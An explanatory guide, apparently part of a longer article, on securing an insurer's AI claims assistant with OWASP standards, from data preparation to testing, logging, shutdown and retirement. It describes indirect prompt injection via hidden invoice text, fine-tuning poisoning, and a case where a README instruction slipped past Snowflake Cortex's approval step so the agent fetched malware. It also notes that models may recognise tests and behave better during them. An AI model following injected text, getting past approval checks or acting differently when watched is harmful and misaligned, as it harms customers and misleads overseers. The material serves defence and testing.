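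The head of security stops the project if the model's correct behavior is the only safeguard against any serious, irreversible harm. The claims assistant therefore doesn't get a tool for changing bank details. Customers must log in and change them themselves.

### Preparing the data and building the assistant

The insurer's data manager decides which claims files can be used for fine-tuning and which documents the assistant can search. *GenAI Data Security Best Practices v2*, a multi-part guide in OWASP's *Resources Library*, covers this work. The second part deals with classifying data and managing it over its lifetime, and the third with training, document stores and memory.

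The record for this stage is a numbered version of the dataset, with a source and a hash for every file. Fine-tuning doesn't start if a file has no known source, or if a sample review finds wrong decisions concentrated around one firm. The data manager should ask whether fine-tuning is worth the risk. If the purchased model handles claims well enough with retrieval alone, the insurer can skip fine-tuning, which removes one route for poisoning and leaves fewer old files to keep.

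During development, the lead developer decides how to implement the planned controls. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November 2026, covers secure designs, identity and protection at run time. Developers should keep passwords and keys out of the model's context window so that the model can't reveal them.

This stage produces the AI bill of materials and a list showing which code implements each control in the threat model. New code doesn't move to testing if one of those controls is missing or exists only as an instruction in the system prompt.

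### Turning a risk into a requirement and a test

A Top 10 entry is too broad for a tester to mark as passed or failed. AISVS 1.0 has 191 narrower requirements in 12 chapters and sorts them into three levels. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. That level suits the claims assistant, which handles personal data and makes decisions about people's money.

For excessive agency, for example, an April 2026 draft of the AISVS chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires that access decisions be enforced by "application logic or a policy engine, never by the AI model itself" (requirement 9.6.4). The insurer can apply this to its own system by making the payment service refuse any account number that differs from the customer's record.

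A tester then sends a request with the wrong account number directly to the payment service, bypassing the model. The service should refuse it and log the attempt. The tester also emails a forged invoice to the complete assistant and checks that no money moves.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has named tests that fit many of these requirements. The pairings below are one reasonable choice.

| 2026 risk | AISVS requirement or chapter | Test | What the insurer checks |
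|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Draft 2.1.1, screen all outside input | AITG-APP-02, Indirect Prompt Injection | Whether a hidden line in an invoice changes a payment |
| Excessive Agency (LLM03) | Draft 9.6.4, enforce access outside the model | AITG-APP-06, Agentic Behavior Limits | Whether the assistant can pay an account not on file |
| Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) | Version 1.0, chapter 1, training data integrity | AITG-INF-05, Fine-tuning Poisoning | Whether the new model favours one repairer |
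| Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) | Draft 9.1.1, limit steps, time and spending | AITG-INF-02, Resource Exhaustion | Whether one email can start thousands of searches |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) | Version 1.0, chapter 8, memory and embeddings | AITG-APP-08, Embedding Manipulation | Whether a planted report appears in unrelated claims |

The version matters because OWASP renumbered some requirements before the final release. In the April draft, 9.4.3 was about logs that reveal tampering. In version 1.0, 9.4.3 is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." OWASP therefore recommends including the version in the number, as in v1.0-C9.4.3.

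A requirement can also conflict with the reason for building the system. Draft requirement 9.2.1 would have blocked privileged or irreversible actions until a person approved them, and its examples included financial transfers and external notifications. Read literally, it would have required approval for every £180 payment and perhaps for every email. But the draft also let a company's own policy define high-risk decisions. The final version calls for human approval of "high-impact" actions, according to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an article for the assurance company LRQA.

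The insurer could reasonably treat payments of up to £200 to an account on file as low-impact. It should record that decision and the reasoning, because an auditor might disagree. It should also review the decision if the limit rises to £2,000.

*The First Real Standard for AI Security* identifies two gaps in the draft. The first is missing thresholds. For example, a requirement to screen inputs with a classifier doesn't specify how many attacks the classifier must catch or how many false alarms are acceptable. The insurer can set these limits itself. The second gap is that some chapters assume control over training, which a company using someone else's model doesn't have. The insurer can ask the model's developer for evidence and treat a refusal as a reason to buy elsewhere.

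Financial services companies can also find checkable requirements in a catalogue published by FINOS, which links prompt injection to controls and those controls to numbered assessment requirements. One requirement covers untrusted input from users, retrieved data and tools.

### Testing the finished assistant

The head of security should choose people who didn't build the assistant to test it, either from the insurer's own staff or from an outside firm. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* gives these testers an eight-phase method for simulating an attack.

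OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends first confirming that each control works on normal cases. Otherwise, testers can't tell whether an attack defeated the control or the control was already broken. Testers then check the ordinary code separately from the model, as with the forged payment request.

Document stores also need a separate access test, in which a tester logs in as one policyholder and queries the search index directly. If the index returns another policyholder's file, the test fails even if the model would not have used it, because the index has already exposed private data.

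To test for injection, the testers email the claims address an invoice containing a hidden instruction. The usual software extracts the text and files it. The testers first check whether a later search returns the instruction, and only then whether the model follows it. Pasting the instruction into the model's input would skip the filters and the search, so a failure would reveal less about the real system. The testers should also plant the instruction in documents that rank low in the search results, since these sometimes reach the model too.

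The testers should also try attacks that build up over several emails. They should attack the approval process too, for instance by making requests look urgent or by sending so many that staff stop reading them.

Approval software can fail even when the people using it are careful. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* describes how the security company PromptArmor got past an approval step in Snowflake's Cortex agent in March 2026, two days after release. An instruction in a project's README file made the agent run a command, and the approval software didn't examine the part of the command that contained the attack. The agent then downloaded malware, which could use stored credentials to steal data and delete tables. Snowflake fixed the flaw.

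A more general problem, raised in the same blog post, is that some models can recognise a test and behave better during it. The draft of AISVS dealt with this only at Level 3, and the post argues that it belongs at Level 1. The argument is sound for any test of the model's behaviour, since the change in behaviour makes the result misleading. The insurer can reduce the problem by making test claims look like real ones and sending them through the normal inbox. Tests of the payment service aren't affected, because ordinary code can't recognise a test unless someone programs it to.

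Testers should record the exact model version, system prompt, tools and permissions, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. They should also list what they didn't test. The OWASP AI Exchange treats an untested route into a document store as a finding, so the project stays in testing until someone tests the route or formally accepts the gap.

### What 300 clean tests allow

Suppose the testers run 300 attacks and none succeeds. When *n* independent tests produce no successes, the highest true success rate that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence is

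*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 tests, this is about 1%, as in the retest after the poisoning. The true rate may be much lower, but at 1% an attacker who sent a few hundred emails would very probably succeed. It takes about 3,000 clean tests to rule out a rate of 0.1%, and about 30,000 to rule out 0.01%.

The insurer has to choose the number of tests and the permitted number of successful attacks before testing begins. If it wants to allow one successful attack and still rule out a rate of 1%, it needs about 473 tests. Repeating the original 300 tests until the system passes is not a substitute, because an unchanged system with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each time but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

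The tests must also differ from each other. Suppose testers run 30 attacks ten times each. If an attack usually either works every time or fails every time, the 300 runs provide little more information than 30 would. If all 30 attacks fail, the upper limit on the success rate is almost 10%. Repeated runs are still useful because a model's responses vary, but they don't replace testing different attacks.

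Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, similarly argue that testers should write attacks that suit the application. The insurer, for example, would learn almost nothing about forged invoices by testing with three hundred requests for bomb-making instructions. Testers also need to repeat their runs because attack success rates change from one session to the next.

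Even 30,000 varied tests would describe only the kinds of attack in the test set. An adaptive attacker looks for something outside it, and may succeed where weaker attackers always failed, as happened with Gemini 4 Argon. The insurer therefore needs more than one release limit. For the claims assistant, it might set these:

- The payment service refuses every forbidden request in its test set. One failure blocks release, because ordinary code will usually fail the same way again.
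- None of 300 varied attacks makes the model request a forbidden action, and the assistant handles at least 90% of genuine test claims correctly.
- Testers who know the design and have a week to adapt their attacks can't move money to the wrong account or obtain another customer's data.

The 90% requirement prevents the developers from passing the security tests with an assistant that refuses most claims. The last limit tests the whole system under more realistic conditions, though it still doesn't show whether the system would withstand an attacker who had a month to work.

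Under the OWASP AI Exchange's rule, a test fails if the potential harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. A company can take account of an alert that would bring a fast enough response. An alert might be enough for a false memory that will have no effect until the next claim, but it is much less useful for a bank transfer that finishes in seconds. The Exchange also warns against dismissing a severe result because it was rare in testing.

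The head of claims signs the release record, which lists the limits, results and any accepted risks. The head of security can refuse to release the assistant. The insurer could then start by letting the assistant only draft replies and payments. If staff find few errors in the first month, the insurer could allow automatic payments of up to £50 on a small share of claims before raising the limit.

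### Which changes require new tests

Test results apply only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and data that was tested. The AI Exchange recommends testing the configuration that will run in production, and repeating the tests regularly and at least before each deployment. Srivastava and colleagues also recommend repeating red teaming, especially when a company restructures the application.

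| Change | Why old results may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | It may respond differently to the same attack | All attacks on the model and the whole assistant |
| New system prompt | A small edit can remove or weaken a rule | Attacks on the model, ordinary claims |
| New tool or wider permission | It creates new paths to harm | The threat model, direct tests of the tool, attacks on the new paths |
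| New data source | Different people can now write to the model | Injection, poisoning and access tests through that source |
| New fine-tuning data | It may add a bias or backdoor | All attacks on the model, comparison with the old model's decisions |

A new model doesn't require new tests of the payment service, because the service applies the same rules whichever model sends the request. This makes controls in ordinary code easier to maintain.

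The insurer can't run every test each time a repairer files a report, so it treats new reports from existing sources as routine. A feed of reports from a new partner counts as a new source. After a small edit to the system prompt, the insurer could run a few hundred automated attacks within the hour and a full test later. If a change fails a test, the old version stays in use.

### Logs and alerts in operation

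After release, an operations manager decides how to respond to alerts and can switch off the assistant without asking the head of claims. The main record is the log, where OWASP recommends recording the date, time, user, inputs, outputs and model version. The draft AISVS chapter on agents adds the permissions in force, tool parameters, approvals and outcome, so that an investigator can reconstruct each action.

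An intruder may try to change the log, so the draft also calls for a way to detect tampering. In a hash chain, each record includes a fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous record's fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = H(recordᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone changes the record of Monday's payment, every later fingerprint stops matching. An intruder who can rewrite the entire log could recompute them all, so the insurer should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system that the assistant and its administrators can't change.

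Logs contain customers' personal information and any text that attackers send. The insurer should therefore limit who can read them, and shouldn't give them to another AI agent as trusted input. An injection that failed against the claims assistant might work on an agent that summarises its logs.

RAND, a US research organisation, recommends continuously monitoring for unusual inputs and outputs, and automatically detecting and blocking suspicious traffic. For the insurer, useful alerts would flag a refused payment request, an unusual number of searches for one claim, and the same odd sentence in invoices from several customers. A refused request deserves attention even though the control worked, because the attacker may be trying different wording.

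Each alert needs a person to receive it and a deadline for responding. If nobody works weekends, the insurer could reduce the payment limit on Friday evening or hold flagged payments until Monday.

### Shutdown and credentials

The operations manager needs to be able to stop individual functions as well as the whole system. After a suspicious transfer, it might be enough to turn off payments and let the assistant keep drafting replies. A leak of customer data could require stopping all outgoing email. A full shutdown should also prevent new tasks from starting, and the draft AISVS chapter includes a deadline for shutting down groups of agents. The insurer should practise these shutdowns before release and check what happens to a payment already in progress.

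A shutdown is practical only if people can take over. Handling 10,000 emails a month at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, or the work of roughly 11 full-time employees. An insurer that has cut its claims team to two may be reluctant to shut the system down when it should. It could keep some trained staff in other departments, or arrange for temporary help from an outside claims company.

Stopping the model doesn't cancel credentials that an attacker has already copied. The assistant should have its own accounts for the mailbox, claims database and payment system, so that the insurer can disable them without locking out its staff. An attacker also has less time to use credentials that expire after 15 minutes than ones that last a year.

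Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 covers replacing credentials on a schedule. Meeting it doesn't show that the insurer could revoke one in an emergency, so the operations manager should time a practice revocation in all three systems. If it takes four hours, the insurer has to assume that a thief could use a stolen credential for those four hours.

### Responding to an injection

Suppose the fraudster's invoice got past the controls and the assistant sent a policyholder's £180 to the wrong account. The operations manager leads the response and takes these steps:

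1. Turn off automatic payments, ask the bank to recover the money and revoke any credentials that the assistant might have exposed.
2. Save the context window and tool calls, then quarantine every copy of the planted paragraph, as in the recovery from poisoning.
3. Use the logs to identify every claim in which the model read that text, including claims where nothing obvious went wrong.
4. Rerun the claim in an isolated copy of the system, with and without the paragraph.
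5. Correct the affected claims, fix the payment tool and add variations of the attack to the regular tests.

Rerunning the claim with and without the paragraph helps distinguish an injection from an ordinary error. If the model chooses the wrong account in 14 of 20 runs with the paragraph and in none of 20 without it, the paragraph almost certainly affects the choice. If both versions fail equally often, the insurer should look for another cause, such as a wrong record or a backdoor.

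If the assistant disclosed personal data, UK data-protection law generally gives the insurer 72 hours to report the breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The insurer may need to report before it knows exactly how the attack worked.

The incident record should state how the text entered, what it caused and what it left behind. OWASP's quarterly roundups can help investigators recognise a known technique. Payments stay disabled until the new tests pass, and the head of security, not the team that built the payment tool, decides when to restore them.

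### Retiring the assistant

When the insurer replaces the assistant, the head of claims and the data manager decide what to keep. They need enough of the logs to answer complaints and disputed claims. They should delete the rest of the customer data, including embeddings, cached answers, old fine-tuning files and copies held by suppliers. OWASP's guide to managing data over its lifetime applies again here.

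Moving the old assistant's memory into the new one would save work but could also carry over a false note about a repairer. The insurer could transfer only entries whose source it can verify, or start with an empty memory. Fine-tuning the new assistant on the old one's decisions calls for the same caution.

The operations manager closes the assistant's accounts, removes its tool connections and redirects the claims address. Someone then tries the old credentials to confirm that each system rejects them. The AI Exchange recommends checking that deleting a source document also removes it from the search index and caches, which is useful at retirement too.

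The retirement record lists what the insurer deleted, what it kept and for how long. The head of security signs it only after every credential has stopped working and every supplier has confirmed deletion. Without this check, an unused assistant could keep access to customer files for years after anyone last looked at its alerts.

### Government guidance and law

Much of the relevant government guidance is voluntary. NIST's 2024 profile of secure-development practices for generative AI extends its general advice on writing software. The profile is for companies that produce models, build applications with them or buy them, and it recommends checking the integrity of training data before use. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) also published voluntary guidance on AI agents.

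Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. It requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. A malicious invoice is such an input, although the article doesn't name prompt injection. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not handling home insurance claims. Article 15 is therefore unlikely to apply to this assistant, even if the insurer uses it in the EU.

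An insurer that also prices health cover in the EU would have to check the current start date. The Act originally set August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the date to December 2027 for uses on that list.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn authorities within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours, as Constantin reports. Most of the remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027, and penalties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

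Constantin points out that this law governs products rather than how a company deploys an agent. The supplier of the insurer's address checker might have to report an exploited flaw in its software. Giving its own assistant too much access would not by itself create such a duty for the insurer under this law. The insurer can still ask its suppliers to warn it as soon as they report a flaw to the authorities.

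An insurer that follows several of these frameworks can use OWASP's crosswalk, which covers 51 vulnerabilities, to avoid collecting the same evidence twice. A match between two documents doesn't show that a control works, so the insurer still needs its own test results.

### How far companies follow this practice

There is little good evidence on how many companies apply these controls from design to retirement. OWASP announced in September 2026 that its generative AI security community had passed 30,000 members. This shows wide interest, but people can join without changing anything at their company.

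Blueinfy says that its clients need less redesign and fewer late fixes when they get AISVS questions early. This is plausible, but Blueinfy gives no figures or comparison group, and it sells security consulting. LRQA, which published Beard's recommendation to adopt the standard, sells security testing. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* says that most teams are furthest from meeting the draft's chapter on agents, but presents this as the writer's impression.

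None of these sources is a survey, and a survey that asked companies whether they "use OWASP" would not help much either, because a company that had only read the Top 10 could answer yes. More useful evidence would come from independent auditors who checked the same requirements at a random sample of companies and published how many passed.
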